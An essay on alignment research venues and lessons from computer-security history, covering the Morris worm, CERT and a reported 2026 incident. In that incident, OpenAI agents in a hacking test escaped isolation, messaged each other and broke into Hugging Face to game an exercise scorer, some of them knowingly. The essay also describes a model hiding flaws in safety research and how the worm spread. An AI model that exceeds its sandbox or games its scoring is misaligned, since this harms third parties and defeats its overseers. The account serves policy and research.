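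In its call for the 2027 track, AAAI (2026) says it wants alignment problems treated as fundamental research questions "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research". Authors must choose between this track and the main one, because the organisers will not transfer papers. Reviewers ask whether a paper addresses a problem central to making AI safe and whether it engages with earlier alignment research, which a reviewer in the main track might not know. Topics range from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to how to evaluate a system that recognises it is being tested.

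A track like this gives authors specialist reviewers and a publication that departments already recognise. It also makes alignment a small part of a very large event. According to the preface to the 2026 proceedings (AAAI, 2026), the main track received nearly 29,000 papers, and the programme committee grew to more than 28,000 people, almost three times its size the previous year.

### The Alignment Journal

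The journal's managing editors are Jess Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, and Dan MacKinlay, formerly of Australia's national science agency. A senior board of eight decides on papers: Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, who also co-chairs the AAAI track for 2027; Vanessa Kosoy, who seeks provable guarantees for AI agents; the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit; the philosopher Seth Lazar; Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who now heads research at the nonprofit Timaeus; the statistician Tim Rudner of Toronto; Andrew Saxe, a neuroscientist at University College London; and Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford and Google DeepMind.

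A separate board gives advice but does not handle papers. It includes Paul Christiano, who originated reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the 2026 Fields Medal in mathematics who works on safety at OpenAI.

Philanthropists fund the Alignment Journal. According to the announcement of its boards, the first year's money came from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools gifts from several donors, with more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and in-kind support from NTT Research. A nonprofit called Principles of Intelligence holds the money until the journal can become independent. One year of guaranteed funding is short for a journal that promises authors a permanent record, and it will need other sponsors before most universities have decided what they think of it.

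The editors want claims whose importance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". A theorem can meet this test, and so can an argument precise enough to be shown wrong. The scope also includes experiments that test such claims, as well as rigorous studies of misalignment in frontier models, the most capable systems of their time. The editors particularly want negative results, including counterexamples to claimed guarantees, so System Z would have been in scope.

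A paper must be correct, must add to the understanding of intelligent systems, and must be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. The third requirement is unusually demanding, because it is not enough that someone might find the paper useful one day. The editors turn down papers that plainly fail without sending them to reviewers, and they name the common cases:

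- reports of what researchers found inside a model, with no formal claim about what such findings can establish
- tests of what a model can do, or tends to do, with no advance in theory or concepts
- new benchmarks and datasets
- training techniques without a principled basis, judged mainly by performance
- attacks and defences that ignore theory
- position papers without a strong technical or conceptual contribution, and surveys that don't synthesise

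This would exclude much of what alignment researchers currently write. But AAAI's track explicitly gives credit for rigorous datasets, benchmarks and tools, so the two venues compete for fewer papers than their names suggest.

The journal also departs from custom by paying reviewers, who are usually unpaid and often late. The founders planned on roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. Under one schedule they considered, reviewers would receive $100 plus $20 a page, with that total doubled for excellent work. They would also receive $100 for each week they beat a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing a public summary of the paper's strengths and weaknesses. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. An excellent one delivered two weeks early, with the summary, would earn $1,500.

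Reviewers stay anonymous while they work. If the journal accepts the paper, it names them by default, and they can sign the summary. If it rejects the paper, their names stay secret. This lets a junior researcher criticise a powerful one without much fear, but a careless reviewer could also get a good paper rejected without being held accountable. The founders worry that paying reviewers could look strange to other academics, or give editors a way to favour friends. Some reviewers can't take the money, including most who work for governments and many foreign students. The journal plans to let them direct it to a charity, which is a weaker incentive.

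*The Alignment Journal* opened submissions to everyone in October 2026, as its founders had planned. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced the change in the journal on 22 October, and authors can now send in a preprint at any time and in any format. The journal posts papers on its homepage while they are under review, so that researchers can volunteer to review them. The homepage lists four papers, including one on when a panel of AI reviewers can safely approve another AI's actions even if no single reviewer is aligned. Three of the nine reviewers' places for these papers are filled. It is early to judge, but finding reviewers seems to take some effort even when they are paid.

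### Separate venues or mainstream ones?

The best reason for a separate venue is that its reviewers know the field. A reviewer has to know the Bell–LaPadula model well to see why System Z matters, and a general conference might have sent McLean's paper to people who had never used the model. A separate venue can also decide for itself what counts as a contribution. Much foundational alignment work has no benchmark to improve, so it does badly with reviewers who expect one, and researchers may turn to other work as a result.

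People outside the field already trust mainstream venues. A hiring committee that can't judge an alignment paper can still recognise a competitive conference. Mainstream reviewers are also more likely to object to assumptions that everyone inside a small field shares. Mainstream review doesn't guarantee quality, since leading conferences have accepted defences for AI models that other researchers soon broke, but mainstream reviewers at least make different mistakes from reviewers inside the field.

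The founders separately chose a journal over a conference because they wanted to publish continuously, avoid organising a meeting, and draw reviewers from neighbouring subjects instead of from whoever had submitted papers that year. These are sensible reasons, but conferences carry more weight than journals in machine learning. An author who sends a good paper to the journal can't also publish the same work at a conference, so a doctoral student who needs a job next year takes a risk by choosing the journal.

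Security researchers faced a less stark choice, because their separate conferences belonged to bodies like the IEEE and the ACM, which computer scientists already respected. Cryptographers had Crypto for specialist work and could take results of wider interest to STOC. AAAI's track is the closest thing alignment has to this arrangement, because it combines specialist reviewing with a parent organisation that outsiders know. The Alignment Journal's parent organisation is little known outside alignment, so the journal's standing depends on that of its editors. At least four of the eight editors hold university posts, which probably matters more to a sceptical department than the quality of the reviewing software.

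For the next few years, the field would do well to keep using both conferences and the journal. Empirical researchers can already have their work reviewed fairly at AAAI. Theorists need the journal more, and they could help it by submitting work they believe a good conference would also have accepted. If the journal receives only papers that conferences rejected, hiring committees will soon notice.

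### Evidence inside the companies

Academic cryptographers could rediscover what the NSA knew because they needed little more than mathematics and ordinary computers. Alignment theorists are in a similar position, but researchers who study frontier models need the training data, internal records and newest models, which belong to a few companies. Outsiders can't use reasoning alone to work out how an unreleased model behaved during training.

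Companies publish a good deal, but they choose what and when. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) is an Anthropic researcher's public adaptation of a document written about a month earlier for colleagues at the company. The NSA usually shared less than that with academics in the 1970s, but readers of such an adaptation can't compare it with the original. Companies also have different reasons for holding back than the NSA did, since they have share prices and competitors to consider, as Anthropic did when it cut evidence from METR's November assessment.

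Peer review works badly for papers about secret models, because reviewers can check whether the conclusions follow from the numbers but can't check the numbers themselves. The Alignment Journal reduces the problem by preferring claims that don't depend on a particular model and by valuing results less if others will struggle to reproduce them. When authors have not shared their code or data, the reviewer's summary is supposed to warn readers. These rules are reasonable for a scientific journal, but they give a company with an important finding about its newest model some reason to publish it in a blog post instead.

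A journal could ask such a company to give one reviewer access under a confidentiality agreement, including the right to rerun the main experiment. The published summary would state what the reviewer checked and what the company withheld. Some evaluators already get this kind of access. Someone other than the company would need to pay the reviewer, and the journal is already set up to do that.

### When papers become cheap to write

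The security conferences grew up when writing a paper took months, so a hiring committee could infer something about a person's effort and skill from how many papers they had published. AI has weakened that connection. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the STOC 2027 committee writes that AI tools make it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them or why anyone cares about them. A correct proof can still come from an author who can't explain it, answer questions about it or say what to try next, so the committee's complaint is not mainly about fake results.

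STOC received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. The committee thought it reasonable to expect 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and perhaps many more without new rules. It adopted the rules, but STOC's public list still has 1,665 papers. By the committee's figures, submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, rose from 12,000 for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027.

Under the new rules, nobody may be an author on more than five submissions. Papers carry their authors' names, and the organisers post them publicly. Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose substantive uses. Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers needn't watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

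The limit of five probably does little against a flood of submissions, because it restricts a few prolific authors while thousands of newcomers can still send one paper each. The video is a better idea because it tests what the committee is worried about. But it could penalise people who speak English badly or dislike cameras, and a determined author can memorise an AI-written explanation. A live conversation would be harder to fake, but the committee could hardly hold one for each of 1,665 papers.

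AI can also help with reviewing. In a trial for its 2026 conference, AAAI gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review, with no score or recommendation. The Alignment Journal describes the results in its plans for using AI. The reviews cost less than a dollar per paper and took under a day. In 5,834 survey responses, people rated them above human reviews on six of nine measures of quality, with a large advantage in finding technical errors. The AI reviews were weak at judging whether a paper was new or important. Only 13.8% of the reviewers said the AI review had changed their evaluation. The models have improved a great deal since then, so their weaknesses may have shrunk.

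The largest controlled experiment so far, according to the journal, used AI to improve human reviews. For the ICLR 2025 conference, an AI agent read more than 20,000 reviews and privately suggested changes where a comment was vague, rude or already answered in the paper. About 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews, and evaluators who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one 89% of the time.

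The Alignment Journal has decided not to restrict AI use by authors or reviewers. Its software will look for errors that an editor can quickly confirm, and reviewers will see an AI report only after submitting their own, so it doesn't influence them. Riedel expects the editors to reject poor submissions by hand at first, whether or not an AI wrote them, which should work while there are few submissions. The founders considered $3,000 per paper a reasonable average to spend on reviewers. At that rate, reviewing as many papers as STOC received would cost about $5 million, so the journal's strict grounds for rejecting papers without review help limit spending as well as maintain standards.

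Papers that take little effort to produce may harm alignment research more than they harm theoretical computer science. A theorist can often have a computer check the proof, which leaves reviewers to decide whether the result matters. Most alignment papers depend on experiments or on arguments about what an experiment means, and software can't yet check those as conclusively. Alignment also has few experienced reviewers, and AI can produce plausible papers much faster than the field can train people to judge them.

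Another difficulty is that the AI that writes or reviews a paper may be the kind of system the paper is about. A model trying to avoid correction could, in principle, leave a flaw in research on how to correct it, or fail to report one while reviewing. In its call for 2027, AAAI asks how people can oversee AI systems that do safety research, and how they would recognise that the oversight was failing. Until someone has a good answer, alignment venues have more reason than STOC to require a named person who understands each paper and will defend it.

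## The Morris worm and what a public incident changed

By 1988, computer security already had conferences, a government standard and twenty years of military sponsorship. On the evening of 2 November that year, a program began copying itself from computer to computer across the internet. Spafford's *A Failure to Learn from the Past* calls it the first major network-wide attack on computer systems. It was a worm, meaning it spread by itself, whereas a virus needs people to pass on an infected disk or program. Its author, Robert Tappan Morris, was a graduate student at Cornell University whose father was chief scientist at the NSA centre that graded products under the Orange Book.

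The internet then connected about 60,000 computers, most of them at universities and research laboratories. Nobody ran the network as a whole, and each site handled its own security, often through a researcher who did the job part-time.

### How the worm spread

The worm could infect only two makes of computer, the Sun-3 and Digital's VAX, and only if they ran a version of Unix based on the one from the University of California, Berkeley. Purdue University's Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, describes its four ways in:

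- The mail program had a testing option, often left switched on, that let a sender supply commands in place of a recipient's address.
- A program that looked up information about users had room for 512 characters of input. The worm sent 536, and the excess overwrote the part of memory that determined what the program did next.
- The worm guessed passwords, starting with the user's own name and going on to a list of 432 words and then the computer's dictionary.
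- Many users had listed other machines from which they could log in without a password, so one infected computer often opened its neighbours.

These computers stored only scrambled passwords, a precaution that would have stopped Allan Scherr at MIT. But anyone could read the scrambled versions, so the worm scrambled each guess and looked for a match. Some sites reported that the worm had found more than half of their passwords.

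The worm did its harm by accident or carelessness, because too many copies built up on each machine. It deleted nothing. A new copy usually checked whether another was already running, and if so, one of the two was supposed to quit. One copy in seven skipped the check and never quit. On one machine at the University of Utah, the average number of programs waiting for a turn reached 100, when fewer than 10 was normal. Computers elsewhere stopped working altogether.

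The usual estimate is that the Morris worm infected 6,000 computers. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report for Congress by the US General Accounting Office, traces this figure to MIT, where someone estimated that the worm had infected 10% of the machines. Others applied that percentage to the whole internet, but MIT did not necessarily have a typical share of vulnerable computers. A Harvard researcher who asked users over the network put the total between 1,000 and 3,000, and Spafford's estimate of under 5% also implies fewer than 3,000.

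The cost is even less certain. The Harvard researcher estimated it at $100,000 to $10 million, but the lower figure must be too low, since two government laboratories alone reported losses of $172,500, mostly in staff time.

### Stopping it

Researchers at Berkeley and MIT had captured copies of the worm by early the next morning, and Berkeley sent out a partial repair before 6 a.m. Staff at Purdue found that creating a directory with a particular name kept the worm out. The MIT group had turned the worm back into readable code by 5 a.m. on 4 November, about 36 hours after its release.

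The researchers were much worse at sharing what they knew. Andy Sudduth of Harvard, whom Morris had telephoned, posted an anonymous warning with instructions at 3:34 on the first morning. The overloaded network took more than a day to deliver it. A Berkeley programmer worked out one of the attacks soon after eight, but his colleagues did not read his message for over twelve hours. Many sites had disconnected for safety, which also cut them off from the repairs, and some administrators learned about the worm from television.

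The NSA's centre held a meeting about the worm on 8 November. According to GAO, attendees concluded that university experts had done most of the work and that government staff had played a small part. They wanted a permanent centre that people could contact in an emergency.

### CERT

The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, paid for such a centre at Carnegie Mellon University and called it the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT). It began with five staff and more than 100 specialists who had agreed to help with problems in their field. CERT could recommend a repair but not order anyone to install it. DARPA expected to pay for three to five years, by which time users might value the centre enough for someone else to fund it.

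GAO dates CERT's creation to mid-November 1988. Spafford says the meeting on 8 November did not create a centre, and that DARPA acted only after an intruder broke into a military network on 29 November and the authorities cut that network's links to the Arpanet. Both could be right if DARPA decided to create CERT before the break-in and moved faster afterwards. But if Spafford is right, the Morris worm, the most famous incident in the field's history, was not enough on its own to get CERT created.

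CERT outlived its initial DARPA funding and still exists. It recorded 132 incidents in 1989 and 21,756 in 2000. Those numbers partly reflect the growth of the internet, but also show that people were willing to report their problems to an outside body. The Energy Department began setting up its own response centre in February 1989, and in 1990 the existing teams formed an international association.

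A centre like this also had plenty of work unrelated to worms. Late in 1988 intruders entered several sites through a flaw in a file-transfer program. Berkeley had distributed a repair in October, but other suppliers had not. MITRE had installed the repair on many of its computers but missed the one the intruders found. Attackers can also learn where a flaw is from a published repair, so somebody had to coordinate suppliers and users. GAO wanted a group of federal agencies to set policy on this for the whole internet, which CERT had no power to do.

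### The trial

GAO doubted that existing law fitted the case. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 did not define "access", and prosecutors had never used it against a self-spreading program. In January 1990 a jury convicted Morris under the Act. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of about $10,000. An appeals court ruled the following year that prosecutors had to prove he meant to enter the computers without permission, but not that he meant to cause damage. The ruling made the Act easier to use against anyone who claimed an experiment had gone wrong.

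Two bills on computer viruses were before the House of Representatives by the spring of 1989, but neither became law. Congress amended the 1986 Act to deal with harmful programs in 1994. Cornell had suspended Morris for at least a year, on the advice of a commission that did not want to ruin his career in computing. He later became a professor at MIT.

### What the worm did not cause

Several things that look like consequences of the worm came before it. Congress passed the Computer Security Act of 1987 almost a year earlier. The act made the standards bureau, rather than the NSA, responsible for security standards on the government's unclassified computers, and required training for their users. USENIX held its first workshop on Unix security in August 1988. Even GAO's investigation responded to a request from a congressional subcommittee, which GAO's report dates to 14 October, nearly three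 weeks before the worm. Unless that date is a misprint, the subcommittee was already interested in the subject and later added questions about the worm.

The evidence that the worm brought in research money is weak. GAO reported in June 1989 that DARPA, the standards bureau and the NSA's centre all supported a good deal of security research, but none of it specifically on viruses. GAO did not attempt a complete inventory, but the work it described, including public-key encryption and formal methods, continued research that was already years old.

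Papers on the worm appeared at the USENIX and IEEE meetings within months, but they did not amount to a research programme. The large promise of public money for civilian security research came in 2002, when Congress authorised about $900 million over five years. This was fourteen years after the worm and one year after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

The Air Force had started paying for computer security research around 1970 because it wanted secure computers it couldn't buy, so disasters did not create the field. Much of that research would not have stopped the worm, which stole no secrets and did not attack the core of the operating system. The Bell–LaPadula model, for example, does not cover a computer too overloaded to do any work. Internet users told GAO that the Defense Department had traditionally cared more about restricting access to data than about keeping it intact. The worm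 drew attention to problems the established field had neglected, including ordinary programming errors, slow repairs and the lack of anyone to call for help.

The response also depended on who the victims were. In December 1987, a program that displayed a Christmas message had spread between IBM mainframes, reportedly in more than 130 countries, and forced some systems to shut down, but it did not lead to anything like CERT. IBM's customers could complain to IBM, whereas the Morris worm stopped the computers of scientists DARPA funded, on a network DARPA had created. DARPA had money and authority, and it personally knew the people asking for help.

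A much more harmful incident can do less for research. In 2017 attackers stole the personal details of about 147 million people from Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, through a flaw for which a patch had been available for two months. In 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to consumers, the states and a federal regulator, but the settlement gave nothing to research. The case probably offered little for a research funder to support anyway, because the remedy was to install the patch. GAO had already described the same failure to install available patches in 1989.

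### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face. No human attacker had directed them. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability on a set of exercises called ExploitGym, with weaker safeguards than it uses in its products, and it meant each agent to work alone without access to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of these dates:

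- Late May: an OpenAI team sees agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet, but the significance does not get through to the leaders who later handle the problem.
- 9–13 July: the agents attack Hugging Face.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announces a break-in by an unknown attacker.
- 20 July: OpenAI connects its own agents to the attack, and discloses this the next day.
- 26 August: OpenAI and a group of outside investigators publish separate reports.

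The outsiders were two METR staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

The agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the exercises. Like the CoastRunners boat, they were pursuing a score, but they did so on another company's computers. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and almost all the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from that group. Many agents had already worked out the expected answers by illegitimate means. From a published description of ExploitGym, they inferred that the scoring program would also check how they had found the answers, so they went into Hugging Face to look for clues about how to fool it.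 OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised and then took part, while a few refused. The main reason to count the incident as a failure of alignment as well as security is that the agents had enough information to recognise that they were exceeding their task.

The known damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models. The company also informed the police. Fortune (2026), citing Hugging Face's timeline, reported in July that the agents took 17,600 actions, most of which failed. The Decoder reported that the agents also compromised credentials on four other platforms.

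After the incident, OpenAI quarantined the model mainly responsible and paused a form of training on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or testing. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company calculates that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

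Outsiders can confirm only part of this account. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. They saw more than a thousand complete transcripts, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the week from 7 to 13 July. The missed warning in May and the quality of OpenAI's response were outside the scope of their review, so the public has to rely on OpenAI for information about both.

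### Four and a half months later

GAO finished most of its work on the worm in March 1989, between four and five months after the event. By the end of November 2026 a similar time had passed since the breach, so it is fair to compare what each had produced by then:

| | The worm, by spring 1989 | The breach, by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New body | CERT, with a second centre on the way | No counterpart to CERT |
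| Money | DARPA paid for CERT | OpenAI moved its own staff and computing to safety work |
| Congress | Two bills, neither of which passed | One bill written in response, still in committee |
| States | 48 already had computer-crime laws | California's governor ordered new rules |

Politicians have responded to the breach faster than they did to the worm, but it has not yet led to the creation of an institution. OpenAI's spending may well be larger than DARPA's was, but OpenAI can cancel it without anyone else's approval.

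Two representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system, and would require companies to report certain incidents within 15 days. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers neither incidents during structured testing nor systems that a company does not offer to others. The breach that inspired the bill began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have required OpenAI to report it.

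Ted Lieu, one of the bill's sponsors, joins the House Democratic leadership in January, so the bill could still advance and its sponsors could still close the gap. Hugging Face's chief executive has not endorsed the bill. He wants mandatory public reporting of attacks by AI agents, according to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*.

### Who has to report an AI incident

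The states have gone further than Congress. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as having enacted frontier AI laws that include incident reporting. California passed its law in 2025, making it another measure that came before the incident people may later say prompted it.

As passed, the California law gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. The definition includes a loss of control that kills or injures someone. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, if the deception shows a substantially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to produce it. It is debatable whether the Hugging Face breach qualifies. Nobody was hurt, and OpenAI had designed the test to produce hacking, but not hacking of its own systems or a third party's.

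How the state applies such wording may matter well beyond California, as Ziosi (2026) also argues in *Trust but Verify*. The rules are still changing. In September, with officials alarmed by rogue AI incidents, Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to draft new safety rules. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, notes that the order revived the "kill switch" from a bill he had vetoed in 2024. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the next steps on mandatory standards and oversight in November.

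Congress could undo some of this. The Frontier Act, as introduced, would stop states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on AI developers. One sponsor has since proposed keeping state laws that protect people better than the federal rules, but Broadband Breakfast found no bill text that reflects this proposal.

Reporting an incident to a regulator also doesn't by itself warn everyone else. CERT existed to circulate information, so that a site in Utah could use what one in California had learned. California's law requires the state to publish a yearly summary starting in 2027, with the reports combined and the companies' names removed. That may be enough to count incidents, but another developer would need much more detail to find the same behaviour in its own agents.

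Public databases fill some of the gap. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on this incident, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), is dated 20 July, the day before OpenAI came forward, and the AI-written summary does not name the developer. Such a database can record that something happened, but it depends on what companies choose to reveal about the cause.

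Reporting duties are also limited because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in four days before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. A deadline that runs from discovery gives the most time to the company that is slowest to notice an incident. Any duty to report would therefore have to come with requirements to monitor agents and keep records.

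### Will a warning shot bring support?

People who worry about AI often expect a "warning shot", a failure serious enough to alarm the public but small enough to survive. Some hope it will prompt action that years of argument could not. The breach, which OpenAI itself calls a warning shot, offers some support for this hope. A developer halted valuable training, two members of Congress from different parties wrote a bill within days, and a governor returned to an idea he had rejected. The incident also had a victim who could confirm that it happened, unlike a laboratory experiment.

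Sceptics expect people to respond to a public incident by patching the immediate fault, disputing what the incident means or blaming somebody's misuse of the technology. People did all three after the Morris worm in 1988. Berkeley repaired the main flaws within two days. The president of the ACM called the worm a prank, while others blamed the sites it had entered for their poor security. Several organisations issued statements on the ethics of computer users. Spafford, who thought the ethics mattered, also warned that programmers would introduce the same kind of flaw again as memories of the incident faded.

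The 2026 breach can also be blamed on a testing mistake or on misuse. OpenAI found that the setup it uses for ChatGPT reduced the agents' tendency to attack its infrastructure more than a hundredfold, so a manager could reasonably conclude that the mistake was to run tests without it. A critic could add that OpenAI had told its models to hack and given many of them impossible tasks. Blaming misuse was even easier. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face wondered whether the attacker had used a commercial model with its restrictions removed or a freely available one. If OpenAI had not traced the activity to itself and said so, the incident might have been recorded as an ordinary crime committed with AI.

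Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent a similar incident as agents become more capable. They are probably right, but OpenAI's response shows how easily support could go to security instead of alignment research. Stronger isolation and faster alarms are security work, which has established suppliers and obvious things to spend money on. Alignment research includes finding out why an agent recognises that an action is wrong and does it anyway, and it is much harder to tell when that work is finished.

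The sceptics describe the first reaction accurately, but in 1988 that reaction did not prevent the creation of CERT. Programmers had already patched the holes and prosecutors had a culprit, but administrators still had no one to call the next time, so DARPA funded the centre. Equifax's failure exposed no comparable gap. An incident seems most likely to help a field when it reveals a need that remains after the repair and that a sponsor can meet cheaply and soon.

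In alignment, incidents still need independent investigation after the fault is repaired. The Decoder reports that METR has called for outsiders to look into the root causes when AI agents misbehave. At present, an AI company decides whether to invite them, which dates they may examine and what they may publish. A permanent body could start as small as CERT did, with five staff, specialists on call and three years of funding from a government or foundation. Unlike CERT, it would need a legal right to see the transcripts, because the evidence about an AI agent is on its developer's computers, not the victim's. Its founders should have the staffing plan and draft law ready before the next incident, because after the Morris worm DARPA acted within weeks but Congress did not act until 1994.

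## Degrees, scholarships and certificates

A permanent body to investigate AI incidents would need trained staff, and universities were slow to train people in computer security. In February 1997, thirty years after Willis Ware's conference session, Eugene Spafford of Purdue University told Congress that only four American universities had a serious centre for the subject. To count, a centre needed at least three professors, a group of students, outside money and recognition from its own university. The four were George Mason, Purdue, the University of California at Davis and the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, which had announced its centre three months earlier.

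His figures appear in *Secure Communications* (1997), the House Science Committee's record of the hearing. American and Canadian universities had awarded about 5,500 doctorates in computer science and engineering over five years. The four centres had produced 16 doctorates in security. Of those 16 graduates, eight were American and only three took academic jobs.

Sixteen is too low as a national total because Spafford left out people who wrote security theses elsewhere. He also ran the largest of the four centres and was asking for money. But he thought only "a few score" American academics did any research or specialised teaching in security, so the total was probably still small.

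Pay was part of the problem, because companies offered Purdue's new security PhDs almost $100,000 a year when a new assistant professor earned about $67,900. Recruiters hired some students before they finished their degrees. Spafford said that any of the four centres could close if it lost one senior professor.

Practical security also had low standing among other computer scientists, according to Spafford, partly because so few outsiders funded it. The military had funded security research for decades, but mainly work on multilevel machines and formal models, and the field's journals and conferences had developed to publish that work. Researchers who wanted to study viruses or protect ordinary networks had more trouble getting grants, publications and tenure. The military's interests therefore influenced who could have an academic career in security as well as which problems people studied.

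Eight years later, *Cyber Security* (2005), a report by the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee (PITAC), estimated that American universities employed fewer than 250 active security specialists, many of whom lacked either formal training or much professional experience. This looks like growth since 1997, but the two estimates may not cover the same people. Spafford also sat on the subcommittee behind the report, so it is not an independent check on his testimony.

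### Titles and scholarships

The government's first remedy was to award universities a title. In May 1999 the NSA named seven universities as Centers of Academic Excellence, including three of Spafford's four. According to NSA (1999), universities applied and were reviewed against published criteria based on the government's own training standards. Applicants had to match their courses to those standards, according to CAE Community, the programme's network of colleges. The title lasted three years, after which universities had to reapply. By March 2002, 23 universities held it and more were joining, according to NSA (2002).

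Awarding a title costs a sponsor very little, and the title gave professors something to show a dean who doubted that security was a proper subject. But earning it depended mostly on whether courses suited government jobs. More than 400 colleges now hold an NSA designation. In 2008, when there were more than 90, Spafford announced that Purdue would not renew its own, arguing that the country could not have that many centres of excellence in one small field.

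Teachers also had to decide what a security course should contain. *Ware to Start?*, written about thirty years after the Ware report, proposes beginning with the report itself. The problems it described remained even though the machines were gone. A teacher's impression, not tested by a controlled comparison, was that students who read the report first were better prepared for formal models and multilevel systems. Even so, the example shows that the field had a founding document worth assigning.

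Scholarships cost far more. CyberCorps, a programme the National Science Foundation (NSF) runs with the government's personnel office, pays students' tuition and a living allowance. In return, graduates work for the government for as long as the scholarship lasted. If they can't find a qualifying job within 18 months, the scholarship becomes a loan.

The first group of students in the Scholarship for Service (SFS) programme, in 2001, had 31 members. NSF's *2021 SFS Biennial Report* (2021) counted 1,076 students on scholarships. GAO reported in 2022 that the programme had awarded about $621 million to more than 4,707 people, or roughly $132,000 each.

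The arrangement works only while the government is hiring. CyberScoop's *Cyber scholarship-for-service students say government has pulled rug on them* reported that agencies froze hiring and withdrew job offers in 2025. Students faced having to repay six-figure scholarships, and more than 200 of them organised to seek relief. The administration also proposed cutting the programme's budget by 65%. The agencies in charge later agreed to defer the deadlines, and MeriTalk reported that they had not yet moved anyone into repayment. Several students told CyberScoop that they regretted signing up. A funder that copies this design should let graduates meet their service obligation in more than one kind of job.

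### The Act of 2002

The U.S. Congress' *Cyber Security Research and Development Act* (2002) was much broader. These are the five-year totals it authorised:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| NSF research grants | $233 million |
| NSF research centres at universities | $144 million |
| Bachelor's and master's programmes | $95 million |
| Support for doctoral students | $90 million |
| Support for future professors | $25 million |
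| Courses at two-year colleges | $6 million |
| Programmes at NIST | About $310 million |

The smallest university programme addressed Spafford's complaint most directly. It would pay a doctoral student's tuition plus $25,000 a year for up to five years. The student would then owe the money back, but each year of full-time university teaching would cancel 20% of the debt, so five years would clear it. Someone who had received $200,000 and left for a company after three years of teaching would owe $80,000.

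An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money separately. The House Science Committee's *Cyber Security Research and Development* (2003) reports that NSF's security research received $28 million of the $47 million authorised for 2003. For 2004, the President requested $35 million of the $64 million authorised. NIST could not start its planned grants to partnerships between universities and companies.

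Nobody seems to have published a total for what the Act delivered over five years. The committee's chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, complained that poor coordination made federal spending on security research hard to trace, according to Route Fifty's *House committee wants data on cyber R&D funds* (2003). NSF said its spending had doubled from $15 million in 2002 to $30 million in 2003, but that increase replaced only about a quarter of what DARPA's security programme had lost. DARPA's programme had shrunk from about $90 million in 2000 to $30 million in 2003, partly because the agency had turned to classified work on attacking other countries' computers.

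Young professors felt the shortage when they applied for grants. In 2004, NSF's main security programme funded 32 of 390 proposals, or 8%, though its reviewers had judged at least a quarter worth supporting. Those odds would have discouraged professors who needed a grant to win tenure. PITAC argued that the steadiness of funding mattered as well as the amount, because people enter a field when they can see a future in it.

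Universities nevertheless trained more people. In 2001 Spafford had surveyed 23 leading universities and found only 20 security doctorates, as Computerworld New Zealand's *Security experts* reported. InternetNews' *Experts See Shortfall in Cybersecurity Research* quotes his later estimate, probably from 2009, of 50 to 60 a year nationally. The Act may have contributed, but demand for security specialists was also rising as businesses moved online. Professors remained scarce. In June 2009 Sy Goodman, who taught at Georgia Tech, told Congress that too few people could train the next generation, according to the university's *Cybersecurity Bottleneck*.

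CyberCorps has a clearer record of filling government jobs than of producing scholars. According to NSF's *SFS biennial reports*, the programme has had more than 5,300 graduates. In 2024 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that there was little public research on the programme and suggested that the programme might be missing a chance to bring people with doctorates into government.

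### The CISSP

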